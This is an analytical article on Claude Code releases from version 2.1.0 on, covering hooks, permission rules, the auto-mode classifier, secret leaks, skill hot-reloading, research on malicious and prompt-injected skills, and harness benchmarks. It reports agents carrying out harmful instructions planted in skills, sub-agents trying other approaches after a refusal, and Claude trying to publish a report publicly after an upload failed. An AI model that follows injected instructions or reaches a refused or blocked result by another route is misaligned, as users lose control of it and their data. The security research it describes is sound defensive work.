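The matcher limits the hook to the two tools that edit and write files. The script receives the details of the tool call, including the file's path. If the file is CHANGELOG.md, the script exits with code 2, which makes Claude Code block the call and give the model the script's error message as the reason.

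According to Anthropic, however, a skill's hooks stay active for the rest of the session. If the skill finds a bad heading and the user then asks Claude to correct it, this hook would block the correction. A sub-agent's hooks stop when the sub-agent finishes, so this check would work better in a sub-agent's definition.

Version 2.1.0 also added the setting `once: true`, which removes a hook after its first successful run. It suits a check that only has to pass once, such as confirming before the first edit that the user is not on the main branch. If the check blocks the edit, the hook stays and runs again at the next attempt. The setting would not work for the changelog hook, because the first edit to any other file would count as a successful run and remove the hook.

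The walkthrough suggests using `once` for the same branch check, but writes the example in the format of a settings file. Anthropic now documents that Claude Code ignores `once` everywhere except in a skill's frontmatter, so if someone copied the example today, the check would run before every edit.

### One tool call from request to result

A PreToolUse hook can return a decision, such as "allow", "ask" or "deny". It can also return a rewritten version of the call in the `updatedInput` field. Before 2.1.0, rewriting did not work with "ask". The release fixed this, so a hook can now change a command and still leave the final decision to the user.

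Suppose a user has the rules from the start of this section and a hook that makes publishing safer. The model wants to run `npm publish`. Anthropic documents the order of the checks, and in the mode that asks for approval they would go like this:

1. The model makes a tool call for Bash with the command `npm publish`.
2. Claude Code runs the hook. The script returns "ask" and changes the command to `npm publish --dry-run`, which lists what npm would publish without publishing it.
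3. Claude Code checks the deny rules, and none matches. A match would have blocked the call even if the hook had returned "allow".
4. It checks the ask rules, and `Bash(npm publish *)` matches. The hook has already asked for a prompt, but this rule would have required one anyway.
5. The user reads the rewritten command and approves it. The allow rule `Bash(npm *)` plays no part, because an ask rule comes first.
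6. Claude Code runs the command and then any PostToolUse hooks, and the list of files goes back to the model.

If the hook had returned no decision, the call would still have been checked against the permission rules, because returning no decision does not approve a call. If two hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code does not guarantee which version it will run, so only one hook should rewrite a given tool's calls.

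### Why a hook is stronger than an instruction

A model may miss an instruction in CLAUDE.md or a skill, or treat it as inapplicable, but a hook runs regardless. Anthropic calls this "deterministic control". *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, which are enforced. Soldani considers confusing these layers the most common cause of losing control of an agent. In his view, writing a company's standards into CLAUDE.md records what the company intends but does not enforce it.

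By default, a tool call continues to the normal permission checks if a PreToolUse hook crashes, times out, or never runs because someone mistyped the path to its script. Exit code 1, which most programs use to report failure, doesn't normally block the call either. A security check that follows this convention could therefore detect a problem without blocking the call.

This default makes sense for a hook that plays a sound or formats a file, since a broken one should not halt the user's work, but it is a poor default for a safety check. Since version 2.1.295, hook authors can set `onFailure: "block"`, which blocks the action if the hook fails. Anthropic recommends testing such a hook by leaving the script out and checking that Claude Code refuses the command.

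A prompt hook sends the details of the call to a Claude model, which returns a decision. The harness starts the hook every time, but the decision is not deterministic because it comes from a model. Version 2.1.0 made prompt hooks available to plugins, which could previously use only hooks that run commands.

### Fewer interruptions

The changelog for 2.1.0 lists "Reduced permission prompts for complex bash commands" but doesn't include an explanation of how. Three fixes in the same release may partly explain the change. Before these fixes, Claude Code wrongly split commands that continued over several lines and asked about the pieces, and it failed to interpret commands that contain other commands. It also failed to recognise some permitted git commands when an option came before the subcommand.

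Anthropic continued to remove needless permission prompts after January. In March, versions 2.1.71 and 2.1.72 let Claude Code run 17 more small programs without asking. Most of these only read or format information. Version 2.1.73 fixed a bug that could freeze the program when it asked for permission to run a complex command.

Version 2.1.0 also removed the prompt for entering plan mode. In this mode the model reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. Removing the prompt carried little risk because plan mode only restricts what the model can do. The release added the command `/plan` so users could enter the mode themselves.

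The prompt at the end of plan mode remained. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. One question about a whole plan seems to get more attention than dozens of questions about single commands, though plans may also simply give people more to disagree with.

### Continuing after a refusal

Before version 2.1.0, a sub-agent could stop working when Claude Code or the user refused one of its tool calls. From that version on, sub-agents can continue and try another approach.

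Letting sub-agents continue after a refusal prevents a lot of wasted work. A sub-agent may have read forty files before it requests a command that the user refuses. If it stops there, the user has paid for that reading and gets no result, even if a different command would have done the job. The change was close to essential for background sub-agents, because at the time an automatic refusal often meant only that nobody was there to approve the command.

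After a user refuses an action, the agent may try to get the same result another way. Someone who refuses a command that deletes a folder may object to that particular command or may want to keep the folder. A bare "No" does not distinguish between the two, and a model trained to finish tasks may well act as if the user objected only to the command.

Version 2.1.0 let users disable individual sub-agents, and the walkthrough's author disabled the one that answers questions about Claude Code. When asked about slash commands again, the main agent gave the question to Explore, another sub-agent. The author also started Claude Code with only its tools for reading and searching, then asked it to change a file. The model replied that it could not and suggested what the user might do. Each test was a single trial with nothing at stake, but the results suggest that removing every suitable tool is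 more reliable than blocking one of several.

Anthropic describes a more serious case from its own offices. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check stopped it. The obstacle here was a technical fault, but critics of the change would fear the same response to a refusal.

In later versions, a user can attach a comment to "No", and Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal before the model continues. In the main conversation, a "No" without a comment ends the turn, so the model does not continue by guessing the reason.

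On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added the setting `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, which makes Claude Code refuse every call that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the agent continue working. It applies to both the main conversation and sub-agents. The setting suits overnight jobs, but it produces many refusals that don't indicate what the user wants.

### Complaints about uneven rules

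Some users found that Claude Code kept asking about commands they thought they had allowed. In *Stop asking me* (2026), one user describes writing more than 80 allow patterns and spending a week trying different colons, spaces and wildcards. Lines that combined several commands still caused prompts, so the user gave up and allowed almost everything. This is one person's experience, and according to the page, a prompt does not show which check caused it.

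The example on that page changes to another folder and then runs git there. By May, Anthropic had documented that Claude Code always asks before running this combination, because git can run scripts stored in the new folder. If the same check existed in March, adding more patterns would not have helped, and Claude Code was working as designed, though the user had no easy way of knowing that.

Other complaints were probably justified, judging by what Anthropic fixed in March. Users saw unnecessary prompts because some rules they saved by choosing "Always Allow" never matched anything again, and because wildcard rules failed on certain commands, including some without arguments. More dangerously, deny rules did not apply to every form of a command, and a user's allow rules could override ask rules set by their company.

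Anthropic has since tightened rule matching further. Later versions check more of the files a command reads or writes, and apply deny rules more consistently when a file can be reached by more than one path. Since early November, if a command matches both an exact ask rule and a broader deny rule, Claude Code refuses it instead of asking.

The user who gave up on 80 patterns was one of many. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed interpreters such as Python, which is close to allowing everything because an interpreter can run any program written in its language. For many people, rules meant to separate safe commands from dangerous ones had become a way to turn off prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

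### Auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic still described auto mode as a research preview in May 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first, but ignores allow rules that would permit almost any program, since these would bypass the classifier. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits in the project's folder, and sends the remaining actions to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and the model's earlier tool calls, except simple reads and searches. It does not receive tool results, so text hidden in a file or web page cannot reach it directly.

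By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to a live service, sending sensitive data to outsiders and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It normally allows `git push origin main` in the project's own repository, so a user who wants to approve each push needs an ask rule. It also takes account of limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but these can be lost if Claude Code later summarises the conversation and drops the message, which can't happen to a deny rule.

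When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives a reason and usually tries another approach. Version 2.1.0 gave sub-agents the same behaviour, but here it has a limit. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it refuses the action and the model keeps working.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people approve 97% of permission prompts, often without reading them. It tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code on programming tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command:

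| | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Mistakes in the test environment could not hurt the testers, who might have been more careful with their own files. The table also does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not block everything, since one customer, the payroll company Gusto, found at least one block in only about 10% of its sessions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a more realistic test would probably still find one, though it might be smaller.

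Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

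Auto mode still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 7% of attacks designed to find its weak points, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it.

Since version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. Deny rules still apply, as do hooks that block a call. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

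## Security when instructions load at once

Version 2.1.0 fixed a bug that could write access tokens, API keys and passwords into Claude Code's debug logs, which are detailed records of what a program did that developers use to find bugs. An access token or API key is a secret code that lets a program use someone's account. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens a model reads.

The log was probably a file on the user's own computer. Claude Fast, an unofficial site, lists a September 2025 change that moved `--debug` output into a file. The user, the computer's administrators and any program running under the user's account could normally read such a file. Other people could see the secrets if the user shared the log, for example by attaching it to a public bug report.

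Anthropic does not list the affected versions in its changelog, and it doesn't appear to have published a security advisory. Another leak from the same period did get an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes how a malicious project could include a settings file that made Claude Code send requests to an attacker's server before the user had agreed to trust the project, which could expose the user's API key. The first safe version was 2.0.65. Without a similar notice for the debug logs, a company can't tell which of its old logs might contain secrets. Updating to 2.1.0 presumably left those logs in place, so a careful user would have deleted them and replaced any keys they contained.

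Similar faults turned up later. In June, version 2.1.161 stopped some commands for managing MCP servers from displaying secrets. claudekit, an unofficial guide, advised people who had saved the earlier output to search it for leaks. In August, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reported a fix for a fault that had caused Claude Code to send users' API keys for other companies' services to Anthropic along with usage data.

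Claude Code can read the user's files, so anyone who can get it to follow their instructions could also obtain a secret in a log.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. The text could be in a web page, an email or a comment in someone else's code. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and does not reliably tell them apart.

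Many defences treat outside text as data and try to stop the model from following any instructions in it. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't work for skills, because a skill consists of instructions that the model is supposed to follow. For example, an instruction to copy every finished document to a backup server could be company policy or theft, depending on who owns the server.

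A skill reads like documentation. Destefanis (2026) argues in *Authoring Agent Skills* that, although a skill is inert text until a model reads it, it is still software because a machine carries it out and it can fail. For example, the check-changelog skill contains no code, but it makes the agent open a file and compare its headings.

Other skills contain code, either in scripts or as shell commands in SKILL.md that run while the skill loads. Someone who would never run a stranger's program might still install a stranger's skill because it looks like written advice.

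### The case against hot reloading

The security objection to hot reloading is that a new or changed skill now takes effect without a restart, so users lose a moment when they might have reviewed it. Skills steer an agent that can run commands on the user's computer, and they often come from strangers, shared projects or the agent itself.

There is good evidence that skills can lead agents to do harm and that some public skills are malicious. It is much less clear that a restart ever gave users a useful chance to review skills.

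### How often agents follow a tampered skill

Schmotz and colleagues tested the danger by inserting harmful instructions into 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. They combined these instructions with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files or locking them for ransom. Others, like the backup line, were harmful only in some situations.

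The researchers ran the tests in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. These are some of the results for the plainly harmful instructions, which an agent should always refuse:

| Agent | Model | Carried out in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |
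| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |

Opus 4.5, the most capable model in Claude Code when 2.1.0 came out, carried out about one in six. Haiku 4.5 is smaller and cheaper but carried out fewer, so a more capable model is not necessarily a safer one.

An attacker can also try more than once. When the researchers put each instruction in five different places in the skill, Sonnet 4.5 carried out two-thirds of them at least once.

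The Claude models followed between 41% and 52% of the instructions that were harmful only in some situations. This result is harder to judge, because an agent that refuses every unexplained backup would be useless to a company that wants backups. The researchers therefore also ran the tests with a written policy prohibiting the action, which generally lowered the rates but did not stop the attacks.

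Hiding the harmful step in a script made attacks more successful. For the plainly harmful instructions, the average success rate rose from 53.7% to 62.8%, and in many cases the model ran the script without checking it.

The insertions were fairly simple, and the researchers expect that an attacker could do better by tailoring one to a particular model. But the models are now old. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes*, and these results do not show how its successors behave. Strict permission rules could also have stopped some of the actions.

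### How many public skills are harmful

Public collections of skills grew quickly. One marketplace went from about 15,000 skills in December 2025 to 73,000 a month later. Researchers who tried to count the dangerous ones got very different results.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, deleted projects, very short skills and non-English skills, then scanned the remaining 31,132 with a program that combines fixed rules with language models. The program found at least one risky pattern in 26.1% of them, and a pattern serious enough to suggest malice in 5.2%. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a risky pattern.

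This count includes careless skills, such as those that ask for more permissions than they need, as well as attacks. When the researchers checked the program against skills they had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its alarms were correct and it found 82.5% of the problems. The false alarms and missed problems nearly cancel out, so the true share would be about 27% if the labelled skills are typical.

Yi Liu, one of the two lead authors, also co-led a stricter study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It started with 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. An automatic scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran each of these on an isolated system with fake passwords and keys. There, 762 did something suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious by hand. More than half of the 157 came from one actor who imitated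 well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

*MalSkills* (2026) describes a program that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills. A manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude models read 6,309 moderately popular skills in July and August 2026. The models judged about one in twenty malicious or suspicious, but the researchers had not finished checking those verdicts by hand.

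| Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 31,132 | At least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
| 31,132 | A pattern that suggests malice | 5.2% |
| 6,309 | Judged malicious or suspicious by a model | About 5% |
| 150,108 | Flagged by a program, then confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| 98,380 | Flagged, run in isolation, then confirmed by hand | 0.16% |

The first figure is about 160 times the last, mainly because risky patterns are often harmless. A skill that connects to a database has to read a password, and a scanner may not be able to distinguish this from theft. The figure of 0.16% is probably too low, since the researchers ran only the skills that had already looked suspicious and stopped each run after a minute.

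Even a small share of malicious skills matters to someone who installs many. If 0.16% of skills were malicious and a user picked twenty at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 3%. In practice, people look for names they recognise, which probably helps, but an attacker who imitates known brands relies on that habit.

Most attacks found so far have been unsophisticated. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub. In 86.3% of them, the skill offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, a trick that predates skills. A few large campaigns account for much of the sample. Screening by marketplaces should catch many such skills, but it misses some. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that already claimed to check for them.

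### What a restart was worth

Hot reloading was a smaller change than the objection implies. Even before 2.1.0, someone who could edit a script could presumably affect a running session, because Claude Code runs scripts straight from disk. The release extended this to new skills and to the text of SKILL.md.

One reply to the objection is that restarting never required users to review changed skills. A restart loaded the files without showing what had changed in them. People also restarted for unrelated reasons, such as installing an update, and a changed skill would have loaded then without anyone looking at it.

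People have a better chance to review a skill when they install it or when someone proposes adding it to a shared project, and hot reloading doesn't affect either occasion. But neither is a strong protection. Schmotz and colleagues argue that users will rarely audit skills in depth, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. In a shared project, a reviewer who checks every line of code may skim a text file that looks like documentation.

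Before 2.1.0, an agent misled by a web page could write itself a new skill, but that skill would not load until the next session, which a person would usually start. With hot reloading, the agent can use the skill in the same session. This matters most when an agent works unattended for hours. During that time, an update to the project's files may also bring in a skill that someone else wrote.

The delay was a weak defence, because a program that can write to the user's skills folder can usually change other files too, including programs the user will run later. So the extra risk from hot reloading seems small compared with the risk of installing the skill.

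### What Anthropic changed afterwards

In January, with version 2.1.19, Anthropic dropped the approval step for skills without extra permissions or hooks. Combined with hot reloading, this meant that such a skill could appear during a session and enter the conversation without any decision by the user. The two changes together weakened review more than hot reloading alone had.

The usual checks on tool calls still apply to such a skill, but they don't make it harmless. An author can list tools in the frontmatter setting `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues explain that this removes approval prompts for the listed tools but doesn't restrict the skill to them. A skill with no list can therefore still do harm if the user's permission rules are loose. The researchers could read the frontmatter of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of those listed any tools, although about half of all the skills in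 the study showed signs that they could run shell commands. Of the skills that listed tools, 59% understated what they could do.

A skill's `allowed-tools` list could also bypass approval prompts that a company's settings required, until Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.74, in March.

In February, version 2.1.38 blocked writes to the `.claude/skills` folder in sandbox mode. This reduces the risk that a misled agent gives itself new instructions, the case where hot reloading matters most. The block protects only users who turn on the sandbox, and does not stop someone else from adding a harmful skill to a shared project.

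According to *Claude Code Changelog*, a Japanese version of the release notes, version 2.1.69 (5 March) stopped Claude Code from loading skills from subfolders that a project tells Git to ignore, such as `node_modules`. JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages in that folder, often hundreds of them written by strangers. Because Git ignores the folder, its contents don't appear when colleagues review changes to the project, so a package could have brought in a skill that nobody had chosen to install. Anthropic further limited subfolder skills in November.

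In May, version 2.1.152 added the opposite of `allowed-tools`, which vibecodehq reports lets authors list tools that the model may not use while the skill is active. This helps an honest author prevent accidents, but a malicious author can leave the list out.

oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとに変わったこと（日本語）* reports that Anthropic began requiring confirmation for scheduled skills on 13 November 2026, which makes it harder for a skill to run unnoticed when the user is away. Three days later, another version stopped sandboxed commands from writing to parts of the user's home folder.

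Version 2.1.332, released on 25 November, added a hook called `PreSkillShellCommand`. It can block the shell commands in SKILL.md that Claude Code would otherwise run as the skill loads. The model can't stop these commands itself, because they run before it has read anything. A company could use the hook to block all of them or to permit only a short list. The hook does nothing until someone writes and installs it, and it doesn't cover harmful instructions in ordinary text.

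The same release added a beta feature that lets MCP servers supply skills to Claude Code, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. A user who connects to a company's database server, for example, may now receive instructions from it as well as data. The operator of an outside server could presumably change those instructions without touching any file on the user's computer, so protecting the skills folder would not prevent this.

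In early December, version 2.1.335 let remote sessions load plugins stored in a project's `.claude/skills` folder. On a user's own computer, Claude Code loads these plugins only after the user accepts a prompt to trust the project. The remote session's virtual machine limits the damage a harmful plugin can do to the user's files, but the project's code is also on that machine.

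## Whether the release made the agent's work better

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether version 2.1.0 improved the agent's work. Someone could run Opus 4.5 on the same tasks under 2.0.76 and 2.1.0, then compare how many tasks it completed, what they cost and how long they took. Each version would need several runs, because a model doesn't do the same thing every time.

Even a good automatic test of this kind would miss much of what Anthropic changed, because it has no user who waits for a restart or answers a permission prompt. To measure the benefit of those changes, someone would have to time people working with both versions.

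### What people said in January

VentureBeat judged that the updates made Claude Code easier to use for people who already relied on it, but did not reinvent it. It reported that users who configured Claude Code and built reusable parts for it described transformative results, while those who treated it as an ordinary assistant noticed its limits more. The release mainly served the first group, since hot reloading only helps people who have written skills. But the pattern doesn't prove that configuring Claude Code produces better results, because people who already get good results have more reason to spend time configuring it.

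The author of the Japanese walkthrough had a more mixed verdict, welcoming the new hooks but not finding that skills had become reliable.

The enthusiastic posts from those weeks are weak evidence about the release. VentureBeat quotes a developer who preferred Claude Code to the rival editor Cursor, and another user who thought Claude Code might count as "artificial general intellect". None of the quoted posts mentions a feature of 2.1.0. VentureBeat dates the discussions to late December and early January, so some of the praise probably came before the release.

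Opus 4.5 was also still new to many people. Someone who started using Claude Code on 8 January got the new model and the new harness together. An experienced user who updated from 2.0.76 and kept the same model could better judge the release's effect, but would still have been comparing different tasks from memory.

### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers have since run the same Claude models in Anthropic's harness and in others. The success rates were close:

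| Model | Tasks | Anthropic's harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80 | 52.5% | 52.5% (SPELL) |
| Opus 4.8 | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% (deepagents) |
| Opus 5.5 | 45 | 80%, 82%, 80% | 82% (mini-SWE-agent), 84% (OpenCode) |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026). Those for Opus 4.8 come from *Harness or Model?* (2026), which used Anthropic's kit for building agents rather than Claude Code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han tested Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their result is striking because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, and its instructions and tool descriptions take up 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

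Liu and Han also measured how much results vary by chance. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%.

A side experiment in the same paper is the closest anyone has come to comparing 2.0.76 with 2.1.0. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 on the 45 tasks in Claude Code 1.0.100, from September 2025, and in version 2.1.263, from about a year later. Opus 5 passed 34 tasks in the old version, and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs in the new one. A year of releases, including 2.1.0, therefore made no clear difference to how many of these tasks it solved.

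This doesn't rule out a moderate improvement. By Liu and Han's calculation, a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time. Detecting a 5-point difference reliably takes about 445 tasks. Opus 5 may also benefit less from a harness than the older Opus 4.5. Results from OpenAI's models provide some evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in OpenAI's own harness than in a bare shell, but the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 4% higher.

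Harnesses matter more when the model is constrained. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of Opus 4.5's. With a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Liu and Han found another such case with the small model Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on 445 tasks. In 34 of its attempts, a response reached the output limit and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. Responses reached Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, as it has done since 2.1.0.

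This is the best available evidence that a specific change in the release could improve the agent's success rate. It is not conclusive, because some of the 34 tasks might have failed anyway, and the improvement from raising OpenCode's limit could still be due to chance. It is also unknown how often Opus 4.5 reached the limit in January. With Opus 5.5, OpenCode and Claude Code were only about 2 points apart on the larger set of tasks.

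*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that token costs differed fortyfold between harnesses, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. According to *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), each successful task cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in a minimal harness, which sent a much shorter fixed text and took fewer turns.

Other tests found no such penalty. Liu and Han paid an average of 42 cents per hard task with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the other harnesses. *Harness or Model?* found that the alternative to Anthropic's kit cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task. The cost of a harness evidently depends on the model, the tasks and the price of cached text, so a comparison of versions 2.0.76 and 2.1.0 would have to measure cost directly.

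### Thirty-five releases of one agent

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how harnesses change from release to release. They first looked at five open-source harnesses: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands CLI and Qwen Code. Four had 10 to 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. The researchers left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

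For their main experiment, they tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, in order from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3. They used the same model for every release, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, and ran it on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study. Under each release, the agent tried 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts. Twenty of the tasks were easy, 25 were medium and five were hard.

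| Measure | Result across the 35 releases |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 23% to 39%, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend |
| Tokens per task | About 391,000 in the first nine releases and 668,000 in the latest |
| Tool calls per task | 6.9 to 14.3, generally rising |

The researchers measured the trends with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if every release scored higher than the one before and 0 if there were no pattern. The correlation was 0.21 for tasks solved, which could easily be chance, and 0.74 for tokens, which is unlikely to be chance.

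Two changes account for much of the extra token use. The text at the start of each conversation, mainly standing instructions and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the model took about 18% more turns. The harness resends the conversation on every turn, so the effects of the two increases multiplied.

Among 35 releases, those with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks but use more tokens, while those with a larger share of fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks. These correlations don't show that features or fixes caused the differences.

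Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used, so a change could pass every test and still make the agent solve fewer tasks or use more tokens.

The study's fifty tasks are too few to judge a single release, and its ten-minute limit may have counted against later versions, which took more turns. Some of its figures for individual releases also conflict, such as the rise in token use in version 0.1.5, which is 52% in one section and 139% in another. The overall trends are more reliable than the results for individual releases.

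The study's warning against assuming that frequent releases make an agent better at its tasks also applies to Claude Code, but its numbers don't, because Claude Code has different developers and much stronger models. The study also gives a reason to measure tokens as well as success, since an agent that solves the same tasks but costs more to run has become worse for its users. Liu and Han's comparison of two Claude Code versions a year apart fits the warning about frequent releases.

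### What skills add

Most coding benchmarks don't use skills, so they can't measure the part of Claude Code that 2.1.0 changed most visibly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields. People had written the skills from existing expertise rather than as answers to the tasks. Agents tried each task three times without skills and three times with them. The instructions never named the skill, so the agent had to find it. Automatic tests checked the results.

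The latest version of the study covers 18 combinations of model and harness, or 9,396 attempts:

| | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 combinations | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Software engineering tasks, all combinations | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Natural science tasks, all combinations | 42.0% | 70.8% |

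Skills helped every combination, by 4 to 26 points. The gain was smaller in software engineering than in most other fields, probably because models' training already covers a lot of programming.

An early version of the study tested the models people were using when 2.1.0 came out. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that Haiku 4.5 solved 27.7% of the tasks with skills, while the much larger Opus 4.5 solved 22.0% without them, so the right instructions could matter more than the choice of model on specialised work.

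These gains are probably larger than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also supplied suitable skills for each task, while a real user may have dozens of installed skills that don't fit. *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026) proposes a test in which agents choose from a library of installed skills, but it has no results yet.

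Tasks with two or three skills gained 19 points on average, but those with four or more gained only 10. Thirteen of the 87 tasks went worse with skills, in some cases because the skill prescribed a complicated procedure when the model had a simpler one that worked.

The researchers also had agents write their own skills before starting. With Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, this lowered the success rate by 8 points compared with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated as fact.

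Skills had existed for almost three months before 2.1.0, so not all of their effect is due to the release. Hot reloading only made them quicker to write and correct. That could lead to better skills if authors use the time saved to test their instructions, or to more bad ones if they save whatever the agent writes. SkillsBench doesn't show which is more common, because no person corrected the skills that the agents wrote.

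The two rows for Opus 4.7 are more relevant to the release. Without skills, Claude Code and OpenHands were less than a point apart, but with the same skills Claude Code was 8 points ahead. How a harness presents and runs skills therefore seems to matter, even when the rest of the harness makes little difference. If 2.1.0 made the agent more successful, its changes to skills are a plausible cause.

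### Keeping plugins up to date

New features in a harness also create work for people who build on it. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,351 Claude Code plugins and 77,773 commits in 1,926 repositories. In the six months after plugins launched in October 2025, the number of commits changing plugins grew to almost nine times its earlier level. Version 2.1.0 came out in the middle of that period, but the growth is not evidence of its effect, because plugins were new and Claude Code was gaining users anyway.

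Plugin authors spent much of their effort on new features, which accounted for 39.6% of commits, compared with 17.2% in ordinary open-source projects. Claude co-authored 34.9% of all commits, so authors were partly using the agent to keep up with changes to the agent itself. Commits don't show how many hours this work took, or how often a new version of Claude Code forced an author to change something.

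Most parts of a plugin can change independently, but the study does identify a continuing maintenance burden in skills, whose written instructions often depend on their scripts. When authors changed both together, the changes were connected 78% of the time. If an author renames a script's option from `--file` to `--path` but forgets to update SKILL.md, the model will run the script with an option that no longer exists. Ordinary programming tools can catch such a mismatch between two pieces of code, but they don't usually check whether English instructions still match a script.

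About a third of plugins combined several types of component, such as skills and hooks. Version 2.1.0 encouraged such combinations by letting authors put hooks inside skills. Combining components can make a plugin more dependable, but the author has more parts to keep consistent.

### When Claude Code got worse

The clearest evidence that a small harness change can affect quality comes from Anthropic's mistakes. On 26 January, less than three weeks after 2.1.0, Anthropic introduced a fault in the Claude Code harness and rolled it back two days later. A member of the team confirmed this to users but did not describe the fault.

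A longer decline followed in the spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April, in 2.1.101 |
| An instruction to keep responses short | 16 April | 20 April, in 2.1.116 |

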